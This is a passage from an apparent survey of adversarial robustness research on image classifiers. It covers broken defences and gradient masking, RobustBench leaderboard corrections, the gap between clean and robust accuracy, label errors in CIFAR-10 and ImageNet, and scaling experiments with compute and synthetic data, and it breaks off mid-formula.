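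Almost all of the thirteen papers had included adaptive attacks, but the authors had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

Tramèr and colleagues, for example, tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at any single point is useless to an attacker, as the defence's inventors intended. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack. This cut the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with the defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

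Some of the other defences failed for more unusual reasons. One network took the logarithm of an exponential near its output. The two operations cancel out mathematically, but computing them made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing them broke the defence. A detector that had reportedly caught 71% of attacks caught none once the attack imitated the class scores of an ordinary picture. Another classifier was so random that it mislabelled unaltered pictures 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit a picture until the classifier got it wrong.

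Such mistakes continued after both audits. SABRE, a defence accepted at a major security conference in 2024, owed its reported robustness to a bug in its evaluation code. When Carlini (2024) corrected one line in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, robust accuracy fell to 0%. In response, a revised version of SABRE added a component that the original paper had not described. This component also contained a bug, and after Carlini corrected one more line, the defence did worse than the baseline.

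### Corrections on the leaderboard

The RobustBench CIFAR-10 leaderboard lists four published defences that classify 89–94% of unaltered images correctly but have a robust accuracy of 1.35% or less. These robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack alone, without any attack designed for the individual defences.

AutoAttack has also missed weaknesses that more specific attacks found. It measured 18.50% robust accuracy for one k-Winners-Take-All network, but running two of its component attacks with more random restarts lowered this to 7.40%. A 2021 defence adds a block governed by a differential equation to a trained network, which is meant to pull disturbed values back to a stable point. AutoAttack measured its robust accuracy at 71.28%, but this fell to 64.20% when the maintainers tested it on adversarial images made using the original network.

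Without this correction, the defence would have led the leaderboard from 2021 until 2024 with 71.28%. The record would have risen by more than five points in 2021, and it would not have shown the 2023 advance from better synthetic images. After the correction, the network with the added block scores 2.4 points less than the network alone, which scores 66.56%.

MeanSparse, another addition to trained networks, also turned out to lower their scores, this time under an attack that used BPDA. RobustBench's automatic warning for unreliable AutoAttack scores covers the differential-equation defence and k-Winners-Take-All, but not MeanSparse.

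### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" case

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and higher scores with it. At the time 72% was close to the record, and other networks had needed millions of synthetic images and far more computation to reach that level.

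The defence makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. The network processes the copies together, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the ten classes. An operation called CrossMax then combines the scores by subtracting each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores, and taking the third-highest result for each class. An attacker who fools one or two layers therefore shouldn't be able to decide the answer.

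Some evidence supported the claim. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a blank picture and altered it, with no limit on the size of the changes, so that the network would classify it as a "cat". Cat-like features appeared. Ordinary networks tend to produce noise in this test, while robust ones produce recognisable shapes. The result also suggested that the gradients were usable.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code. Under AutoAttack, it scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The claimed 72% came from larger networks, trained for longer, which the inventors had not released, so outsiders could not re-test that figure directly.

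Two checks suggested gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture and found many sharp spikes, which mostly came from the random noise. They also retrained the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack should then have succeeded every time, but it did so only 60% of the time.

They went on to build a stronger attack in stages, each adding to the one before:

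| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepare the images on a copy that averages the scores, without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Average more draws and change the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax from the copy used to prepare the attack made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. Images prepared on this simpler copy also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient. The scores come from only 100 test images per benchmark, which leaves an uncertainty of several points, but that is far too small for the claim to hold. The recognisable cats are poor evidence of robustness because, although robust networks usually produce such shapes, other networks can too.

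The evaluators had made a serious mistake of their own. The attack in their first version ran in stages, and each stage measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. Every stage could therefore use the full budget of 8/255 again, and the changes grew to as much as ten times the permitted size. A low score at 80/255, almost a third of the full range, is weak evidence about a defence claimed to be robust to 8/255. After Fort found the bug, the evaluators published a corrected version, thanked him in it, and added results from Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had tested the defence separately with another attack and got about the same result.

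A bug in an attack can make a defence look weaker than it is, just as a bug in a defence's evaluation can make it look stronger. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered pictures and using a separate program to check that each change is within the allowed limit and that the original classifier gets the picture wrong.

### Doubts about the top entries

The CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% was set by an ordinary network with adversarial training, the kind of defence that has held up best. Newer attacks have barely lowered the scores of such networks. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the scores of the record holder and a smaller network from the same paper by just 0.01 and 0.06 points. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) tested a small network with ordinary adversarial training and averaged weights. The network scored 54.17% against 50 steps of PGD, 50.49%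 against AutoAttack and 50.51% against another recent attack.

The same benchmark shows how misleading a weak test can still be. One low-compute training method averaged 50.74% under ten steps of PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs. At least one of those runs had probably lost nearly all its robustness, which ten-step PGD barely revealed.

MixedNUTS, sixth on the CIFAR-10 board, combines an accurate ordinary classifier with a robust one. This gives it a clean accuracy of 95.19%, the second highest in the top ten. Its robust accuracy is 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under an adaptive version its authors designed. The drop for the CIFAR-100 version was also small, from 41.91% to 41.80%. These are good signs, but RobustBench lists no outside attack on either version. The history of adaptive tests by a defence's own authors is a reason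 for some caution, though the record doesn't depend on MixedNUTS.

Pan and Yao warn that the hundreds of millions of synthetic images behind the leading scores may blur the distinction between training and test images, and so bias robustness estimates upward. They cite another work for this and do not measure the bias themselves. This problem would differ from gradient masking, because the attacks on the test images are just as strong whatever the training data. A network might be truly robust on CIFAR-10's test set but less robust on new photographs of the same ten classes. Testing the leading networks on such photographs would check for this better than any new attack.

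In its survey of recent work, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues found in 2025 that the TRADES training loss can mask gradients at certain settings of batch size, learning rate and β. This deserves checking because TRADES is widely used, including for the vision transformers that reached 74.97% in 2025. Talluri also cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, but doesn't give the margins. The survey is a rough guide because it says Croce and Hein found overestimates of more than ten points "in most cases", when they found them in 13 of 49 cases.

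The 76.63% reported in September 2026 for a network of oscillators with random starting positions is probably the least secure of the recent high scores. When Croce and Hein evaluated randomised defences in 2020, robust accuracy was more than ten points below the published figure in seven of nine evaluations. The strongest attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" averaged the gradient over about 100 random draws, while the oscillator network's own test used 20. The two networks are quite different and the new score may well hold up, but it needs an independent test with more averaging.

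Talluri reports another recent failure among randomised defences. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean a picture before classifying it, and its robustness collapsed in 2025 when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly. One of the ICLR 2018 defences used an older generator in much the same way, and its robust accuracy fell from 46% to 9%.

### Claimed progress and measured progress

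Croce and Hein's re-evaluation is the best source for comparing published claims with later measurements, because they ran one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, on many networks. They tested 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, as well as randomised defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported for all but one of the 49, and the exception differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than ten points for 13 networks and more than thirty for eight of those.

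Their results include 28 networks tested on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The table shows the four highest claims and two well-known methods for comparison.

| Method | Published claim | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Carmon, with outside images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
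| TRADES | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Eighteen of the 28 networks had a published score above Mądry's, but only ten of those stayed ahead of it under AutoAttack. Three of the four networks with the highest published scores turned out to be less robust than Mądry's, the oldest of the group. All three used some variant of adversarial training, so that label alone doesn't guarantee much robustness. For adversarial interpolation, the lower score came almost entirely from the choice of loss. Its accuracy was 71.40% under an attack on the usual cross-entropy loss, but 37.54% under one on AutoAttack's ratio loss.

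Ordinary adversarial training has held up well under stronger attacks. The measured robust accuracy of Mądry's network fell three points between 2018 and 2020 and has not fallen since. TRADES and Carmon's network also lost about three points, so the gaps between the three hardly changed. Carmon's lead over Mądry was 15.5 points both in the published scores and under AutoAttack. The gains on the leaderboard are therefore mostly real. Its scores for older networks also come from AutoAttack, so old overestimates did not cause the later slowdown.

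Published claims made progress look much faster than it was. Among the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the highest published claim was 21.7 points above Mądry's, but the highest AutoAttack score was only 15.5 points above his. The difference is larger for networks trained without outside images, the best of which was only 9.4 points ahead under AutoAttack. The highest claim, 68.7%, dates from September 2019, and the leaderboard record did not pass that level until February 2023.

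## How far robust models trail ordinary ones

The gains in robust accuracy confirmed by re-testing are large, but they started from a very low level. Defended classifiers are also less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The leading defended models trail by roughly four to six points on CIFAR-10 and by more on harder benchmarks.

Whether robust accuracy has grown more slowly than clean accuracy since 2018 depends on the benchmark and the unit used to measure growth.

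### Clean and robust records side by side

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to its limit before RobustBench existed. *GPipe* reported 99.0% in November 2018, up from a previous best of 98.5%, and a network called BiT-L reached 99.37% in 2019. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the paper that introduced the vision transformer, reported 99.50% in October 2020. The same month, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* reported 99.70%, which still appears to be the record.

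Clean accuracy had more room to improve on ImageNet. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (May 2018) reached 85.4% with a network first trained to predict the hashtags of about a billion Instagram pictures. *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) got 86.4% from the same design, mainly by adjusting its last layers to larger pictures. In June 2021 Dai and colleagues reached 90.88% with a network called CoAtNet. *CoCa* (2022), a network trained on both labels and captions, reached 91.0%, and *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) raised this to 91.1% with a new optimiser.

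The table gives the highest published score by the end of each year.

| Year | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 99.0% | 44.04% | 85.4% | – |
| 2019 | 99.37% | 59.53% | 87.54% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | 99.70% | 65.87% | 88.61% | 38.14% |
| 2021 | 99.70% | 66.56% | 90.88% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | 99.70% | 66.56% | 91.0% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | 99.70% | 71.07% | 92.4% | 59.68% |
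| 2024 | 99.70% | 73.71% | 92.4% | 71.0% |
| 2025 | 99.70% | 74.97% | 93.6% | 71.0% |

The last robust score in each column comes from outside the leaderboard.

The two latest records for clean accuracy on ImageNet may be unreliable. *OmniVec* (2023) reports 92.4% for a network that handles several kinds of data, such as pictures, video and depth maps. Before its final fine-tuning, the network scored 88.6%, about the same as an ordinary vision transformer. *OmniVec2* (Srivastava and Sharma, 2025) reports 93.6% after fine-tuning but elsewhere gives 89.3% for ImageNet, without explaining the difference. If neither record is valid, the highest clean accuracy is about 91%. A more recent result, 89.3% in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), is a record for a more restrictive test called linear probing, in which researchers freeze the network and train only a final linear layer.

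These clean-accuracy records all depend on outside data. The vision transformer reached 99.50% on CIFAR-10 only after pretraining on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million pictures. The best network that Foret and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 alone scored 98.6%. That score is a fairer comparison for a defended classifier trained without extra images, but the one-point difference is tiny next to a gap of 25 points or more.

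### Label errors and the limit on clean accuracy

Some test labels are wrong, so a perfect classifier would not score 100%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and then showed each flagged picture to five crowd workers. The algorithm flagged 275 of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10. For 54 of them, or 0.54% of the test set, fewer than three workers accepted the given label. The workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative for only 18 of the 54 and reached no majority for 32.

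The record classifier gets only 30 test pictures wrong, so it must agree with at least 24 of the 54 doubtful labels. At this level a higher score may only mean that a classifier has learned the labellers' habits, so the difference between 99.5% and 99.7% is not good evidence of better vision.

ImageNet has many more errors. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 in the validation set, or 5.83%, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an estimate of about 20%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough check so far in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators checked all 50,000 pictures, with suggestions from several models, and found about 12% of the labels wrong. In 3.8% of the pictures they found none of the 1,000 classes. The other wrong labels name something that isn't in the picture. For example, a photograph labelled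 "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake. The annotators traced that photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

By their count, the original label is right for 43,964 pictures. A classifier that always named something in the picture could therefore score at most 87.9% on the original labels. Every record since 2020 is higher than that, so the record-holding models must be reproducing some of the labeling mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues had already found that larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

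Volkov and colleagues also re-scored several leading classifiers. The strongest, EVA-02, scored 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones, leaving out the pictures with no listed class. On pictures with a single class where the old and new labels agree, it scored 96.91%. Where the labels disagree, it got only about a third right, and these pictures account for two thirds of its remaining errors. Some of the disagreements may be mistakes by the annotators, who were not experts on snakes or most other animals. Even so, ordinary classifiers are probably much closer to the highest achievable accuracy on ImageNet than a score of 91% suggests.

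Label errors also limit robust accuracy, but they explain little of the gap. In ImageNet, 12% of labels are wrong, far less than the 40% of images that a classifier may get wrong under attack.

### The cost of robustness in clean accuracy

Papers on defended classifiers usually give the clean accuracy of their own network without that of a comparable ordinary one. Bunzel supplied the missing comparison for all 186 defended classifiers on four RobustBench leaderboards. The measure is a simple difference:

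gap = clean accuracy of the defended classifier − clean accuracy of an ordinary one

The WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models* has a clean accuracy of 93.25%. This is 6.25 points below the best ordinary score on Bunzel's list, 99.50%, and 2.09 points below the list's score for the same architecture, 95.34%.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of ordinary classifier, so Bunzel used several baselines. Four are scores from Papers with Code, a website that collects benchmark results: the best, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best up to the year the defended classifier appeared. The fifth is the score of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. The table gives the mean gap in percentage points.

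| Leaderboard | Classifiers | Best ordinary score | Median ordinary score | Best in the same year | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

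The ℓ2 leaderboard limits the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 0.5. Bunzel considers this a weaker attack than changing every pixel by up to 8/255, which would explain the smaller gap.

The means include some extreme cases, such as a small CIFAR-10 network trained to be provably robust, which is 54.77 points below the best ordinary score. But even the ten most robust classifiers on each ℓ∞ leaderboard trail the best ordinary score, by a mean of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The gap is much larger on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which have more classes than CIFAR-10.

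Comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture shrinks the gap by about a third on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet. That part of the gap arises because robustness researchers use older designs, which are otherwise compared with the best ordinary networks of any kind. The robust model beats its matched ordinary one in only two of 184 comparisons, both times by 0.4 points or less.

The matched figures are the weakest part of the comparison. For 94 of the 184 matched classifiers, Bunzel found no published score for the exact architecture and used the score of a related architecture. For the WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel used the 95.34% score of a smaller network, the WideResNet-40-8. The list gives a higher score, 96.0%, for the WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than the WideResNet-70-16. A properly trained ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably score higher than both, so the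 true gap is probably wider.

The gap also depends on how the ordinary network was trained. Foret and colleagues trained ordinary WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways, and their clean accuracy ranged from 96.5% to 98.4%. Carmon's defended network of the same design reaches 89.69%, which is 6.3 points below Bunzel's figure but 8.7 below Foret's best. On ImageNet all 30 matches are exact, but the ordinary scores come from an older training recipe and better ones exist, so the 8.5-point gap is probably too small as well.

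On CIFAR-100 the error seems to go the other way. Bunzel puts the top CIFAR-100 classifier, which scores 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a stand-in score of 95.34%, which is exactly the WideResNet-40-8's score on CIFAR-10 and looks like it was carried over from the wrong benchmark. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 in the list scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The mean over exact matches, −13.96 points, is safer, though it covers only ten classifiers.

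The list of ordinary records also has gaps, because Hugging Face, which hosts the surviving Papers with Code lists, has trimmed them. Bunzel's best scores for 2018 are 93.57% on CIFAR-10 and 80.62% on ImageNet, but the original papers report 99.0% and 85.4%. The list includes Foret's CIFAR-100 record of 96.08% but not the 99.70% on CIFAR-10 from the same paper. It dates an ImageNet score of 90.20% to 2020, but Foret and colleagues put the record at 88.61% that October, so the higher score may belong to 2021. Even for 2021 it is too low, because CoAtNet scored 90.88% that year. The lists "without extra data" have the same top scores as the full lists, including *CoCa*'s 91.0%, even though *CoCa* was trained on huge outside datasets. Some of the figure captions are also wrong. According to one, no defended CIFAR-10 classifier exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.49%.

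None of these problems puts the overall finding in doubt, but the 2018 figures affect the trend. Measured against the correct ordinary record of 99.0%, Mądry's network was 11.9 points behind in 2018. The gap then fell to 8.6 points for Gowal's network in 2020, 6.0 for Bartoldson's in 2024 and 3.9 for Wu's vision transformer in 2025. If the 2018 record were taken as 93.57%, Mądry's network would be only 6.4 points behind, and the gap at the top of the leaderboard would seem hardly to have changed by 2024. Researchers have therefore raised robust accuracy while also recovering clean accuracy. According to some theories, part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, but the leaderboard results don't yet show where that limit might be.

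### Three ways to compare the gains

A gain of one percentage point matters far more at 99% accuracy than at 50%. There are at least three reasonable ways to compare progress in clean and robust accuracy, and they give different results.

The simplest is to count the points gained. Another is to divide the old error by the new one, so that a fall from 2% to 1% counts the same as a fall from 50% to 25%. A third uses log-odds, where p is the accuracy as a fraction:

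log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The odds, p / (1 − p), are the number of pictures the classifier gets right for each one it gets wrong. Under attack, Mądry's network got 0.79 right for each one wrong, which is a log-odds of −0.24. Wu's got 3.0 right for each one wrong, which is a log-odds of 1.10 and a gain of 1.34. Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so going from 1% to 2% counts the same as going from 98% to 99%.

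| Series | Start | End | Points gained | Error divided by | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 clean, 2018–2025 | 98.5% | 99.70% | 1.2 | 5.0 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 robust, 2018–2025 | 44.04% | 74.97% | 30.9 | 2.2 | 1.34 |
| ImageNet clean, 2019–2023 | 87.54% | 92.4% | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet robust, 2019–2023 | 29.22% | 59.68% | 30.5 | 1.8 | 1.28 |

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy has improved more than robust accuracy when measured by the reduction in errors. In a test set of 10,000 pictures, the best ordinary classifier went from 150 errors to 30, a factor of 5, while the best defended one went from 5,596 errors under attack to 2,503, a factor of 2.2. Robust accuracy gained 26 times as many percentage points as clean accuracy, but clean accuracy had only 1.5 points left to gain.

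Clean accuracy has gained slightly more in log-odds, but small changes to the start or end point can reverse this. The calculation starts from 98.5%, the record before *GPipe*. Starting from *GPipe*'s own 99.0%, also from 2018, reduces the clean gain to 1.21 and puts robust accuracy ahead. Stopping at 99.50%, which would be reasonable given the doubtful labels, also puts robust accuracy ahead. The two gains are best treated as tied, since 20 test pictures can change which is larger.

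Whether clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has grown faster depends more on the period than on the unit of measurement. Before October 2020, clean error fell by a factor of 5.0 and robust error by a factor of only 1.6. Since then, the clean record has not moved, while robust accuracy has risen from 65.87% to 74.97%.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy improved more than clean accuracy in all three units, even with the uncertain 92.4% as the clean record. This is also true with the highest later scores, 93.6% clean and 71.0% robust. By those scores, clean error has fallen by a factor of 1.9 since 2019 and robust error by a factor of 2.4. Label errors have probably slowed the growth of clean accuracy, so this doesn't show that robustness is the easier problem.

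The best unit depends on what the number is for. Percentage points measure how many more attacked pictures out of every hundred a classifier now handles. The error rate matters more for a system that must almost never fail, and a robust error of 25% is still very high after seven years of work. Log-odds are useful for comparing rates of progress from very different starting points, but they don't directly describe anything a user would notice.

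The lag is much easier to see in the level of accuracy than in its rate of growth. *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* reports that Inception V2, a network from 2015, classified 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. The best robust accuracy on ImageNet, reported in 2024, is 71.0%, which puts it about a decade behind clean accuracy by this measure.

### Ordinary classifiers under attack

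So far, ordinary classifiers have not become robust on their own as they have improved. RobustBench includes one for reference, a WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy. The lag would matter less if better ordinary classifiers did become robust, because robust accuracy would eventually follow clean accuracy.

That network is small and was trained on only 50,000 pictures. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) ran a better test by attacking the networks behind the 2018 ImageNet record, which were trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet. Orhan compared them with an ordinary network of the same family trained on ImageNet alone, and with one trained against attacks. In the table, "transferred attack" means that Orhan prepared the altered pictures on a different network.

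| Network | Clean | Transferred attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.3% | 69.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Instagram, same size | 82.2% | 78.3% | 34.4% | 0.1% |
| Instagram, twice as wide | 84.2% | 80.7% | 40.7% | 0.3% |
| Instagram, largest (2018 record) | 85.4% | 82.6% | 29.7% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 65.3% | – | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Nearly all the robustness that more data seemed to bring under ten steps of PGD disappeared under 50 steps, while the adversarially trained network lost only about eight points. The attack could change each pixel by up to 6% of the picture's highest pixel value, or about 15/255, which is nearly four times the usual ImageNet budget. The Instagram networks might keep some accuracy at 4/255, but the adversarially trained network withstood the attack at 15/255, so that budget was not too large for a network to resist.

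The Instagram networks did improve on image changes that weren't designed to fool them. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. Its score is a network's error relative to that of AlexNet, an early network whose error is set at 100, so lower is better. The ImageNet-only network scored 66.6, the Instagram network of the same size scored 51.7, and the largest Instagram network scored 45.7.

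Orhan discusses a theory by Gilmer and colleagues that adversarial examples are the worst case of a general sensitivity to changes and ordinary damage is the average case, so robustness to the two should improve together. The ten-step results fit this theory. The 50-step results don't necessarily refute it, because the Instagram networks took more steps to fool, so the nearest adversarial example may have moved somewhat further away while staying within the budget. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget would not show such an improvement, which would also be of little use in defending against an attacker with that budget.

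A more recent study seems at first to show that scale does help. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled pictures that a classifier gets wrong after the change. It fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters:

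attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(parameters)

The formula predicts 34% for a network with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Individual networks can differ greatly from these predictions. DINOv2-G, with 1.14 billion parameters, had the lowest rate at 10.3%, about half what the formula predicts.

When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted network size and training data together, ten times more parameters lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while ten times more data lowered it by only 0.5. More data seemed to help more when considered alone, by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase, but large networks usually train on large datasets. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. DINOv2-G trained on 142 million selected images and did slightly better than networks trained on about 155 times as many.

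However, these "attacks" were mostly random or natural changes. The six groups were random shifts in colour, contrast and brightness, two kinds of geometric mask over the picture, inserted or altered objects, the damaged pictures of ImageNet-C, and drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes. The changes could be large and easy to see, but no algorithm searched for the version most likely to fool a particular network. The study therefore measures something close to average-case robustness, and its scaling law can't be compared with an AutoAttack score.

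An experiment by Zimmerli and colleagues suggests that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. They trained three ordinary ResNet-50 networks further on pictures with geometric masks. The networks learned to cope with masks of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not with masks in new colours.

Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Orhan's results give reason to doubt that the trend would hold under such attacks. The largest Instagram network was the best of its family on corrupted images but still scored 0.0% under 50 steps of PGD.

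## Training experiments on compute and data

Larger models and more training have improved the robust accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers, but growing larger has not made ordinary classifiers robust. Since 2023, several groups have measured how much adversarial training gains from more compute, larger networks and more training images. On CIFAR-10 the gains have been small and have required a lot of compute, and one group predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. On ImageNet, a single large training run beat the previous record by eleven points.

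### A grid of 320 CIFAR-10 networks

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much longer computing power could keep raising robust accuracy. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours, and varied six things:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-28-10, 34-10, 34-20 or 70-16 |
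| Training loss | Mądry's original loss or TRADES |
| PGD steps during training | 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 |
| Activation function | ReLU or GELU |
| Training length | 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with averaged weights |
| Additional images | None or 1 million synthetic |

The options multiply to 320, one network for each combination. The most expensive runs used about a hundred times as much compute as the cheapest. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, took the highest AutoAttack score in each bin, and fitted a curve to those scores:

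robust accuracy (%) = C × FLOPs^α

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that training requires. The best fit had C = 50.86 and α = 0.01, with an R² of 0.76, so the curve accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 scores.

On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies accuracy by 10^α, which is 1.023 here. The best of the 320 networks scored 60.14%, so ten times the compute would raise its accuracy to about 61.5%, and a hundred times would raise it to about 63.0%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95, so a tenfold increase in compute would use about nine times as much electricity.

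The exponent of 0.01 has only one significant digit, so the true value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015. Over that range, ten times the compute gives between 60.8% and 62.3%, a small gain either way. The rounding matters much more for longer extrapolations, since reaching 70% would take about 25,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.015 and more than ten trillion times with an exponent of 0.005.

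Earlier in 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues had already reached 70.69% with far less compute than the curve predicts for that accuracy. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, they trained a WideResNet-70-16, the largest design in the grid, on about 100 million images, counting repeats, compared with 20 million in the grid's longest runs. That is roughly five times the compute, for which the curve predicts 61.1%. The extra nine or ten points came mostly from 50 million synthetic images made by a better generator.

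The curve therefore shows how compute affects robust accuracy when the supply of training images is nearly fixed, since none of the 320 networks had more than about a million distinct images to learn from. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a model to predict a network's AutoAttack score from its settings, and it relied most on the use of synthetic data, the training loss and the number of parameters. Scores varied widely with the choice of loss and with weight averaging when networks were trained without synthetic images. Adding synthetic images made those choices matter less and network size matter more.

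### A published score that resisted reproduction

One of the 320 combinations repeated a setup from Gowal and colleagues, who in 2021 reported 63.58% robust accuracy for a WideResNet-70-16 trained with TRADES, ten PGD steps, 400 epochs, averaged weights and a million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with the same settings.

They had written their own training code, guided by the papers and the released code, and checked the architecture and settings repeatedly. They also copied small details, such as not updating the network's normalisation statistics while computing the attack. They never found the cause of the difference, and suspect that such methods depend on unidentified details of the training setup.

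On the fitted curve, gaining the missing 3.7 points would take nearly 400 times the compute. Unknown implementation details therefore mattered more than the experiment's entire hundredfold range of compute, and the low scores may also have distorted the exponent. The paper gives no confidence intervals because repeated runs would have taken too much compute. One of the largest networks took more than 16 days to train on a machine with four GPUs.

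This doesn't cast much doubt on the RobustBench leaderboard. RobustBench tests the weights a group releases, so its scores hold even if nobody can repeat the training. A WideResNet-70-16 that Gowal and the same co-authors trained with a million synthetic images scores 64.20% there. The newer recipe from *Better Diffusion Models* also seems easier to reuse, since Peng's group and Bartoldson's group both started from it and got higher scores than the original.

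### A scaling law that includes image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Each network saw almost every image only once, so longer runs used more new images. They also made seven image sets of different quality, partly by stopping one generator after fewer steps.

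They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a trained network extracts from generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means that the statistics match exactly. The seven sets had FIDs ranging from 35.54 to 1.65.

Their main formula predicts the loss under attack on the CIFAR-10 test images:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

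N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. The form comes from a 2022 study of language models known as Chinchilla. Bartoldson and colleagues added the effect of image quality, which simplifies to

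E′ = E · (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = B · (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse images raise the floor E′. They also shrink the part of the loss that a larger number of images can remove, so both effects make extra data less useful. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy, written as a fraction:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

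This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which is usually about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

The record network is a good test of the formula, because it was larger than any network used in the fit and trained on more images. It has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images, including repeats. With the best images, at an FID of 1.65, the three terms are

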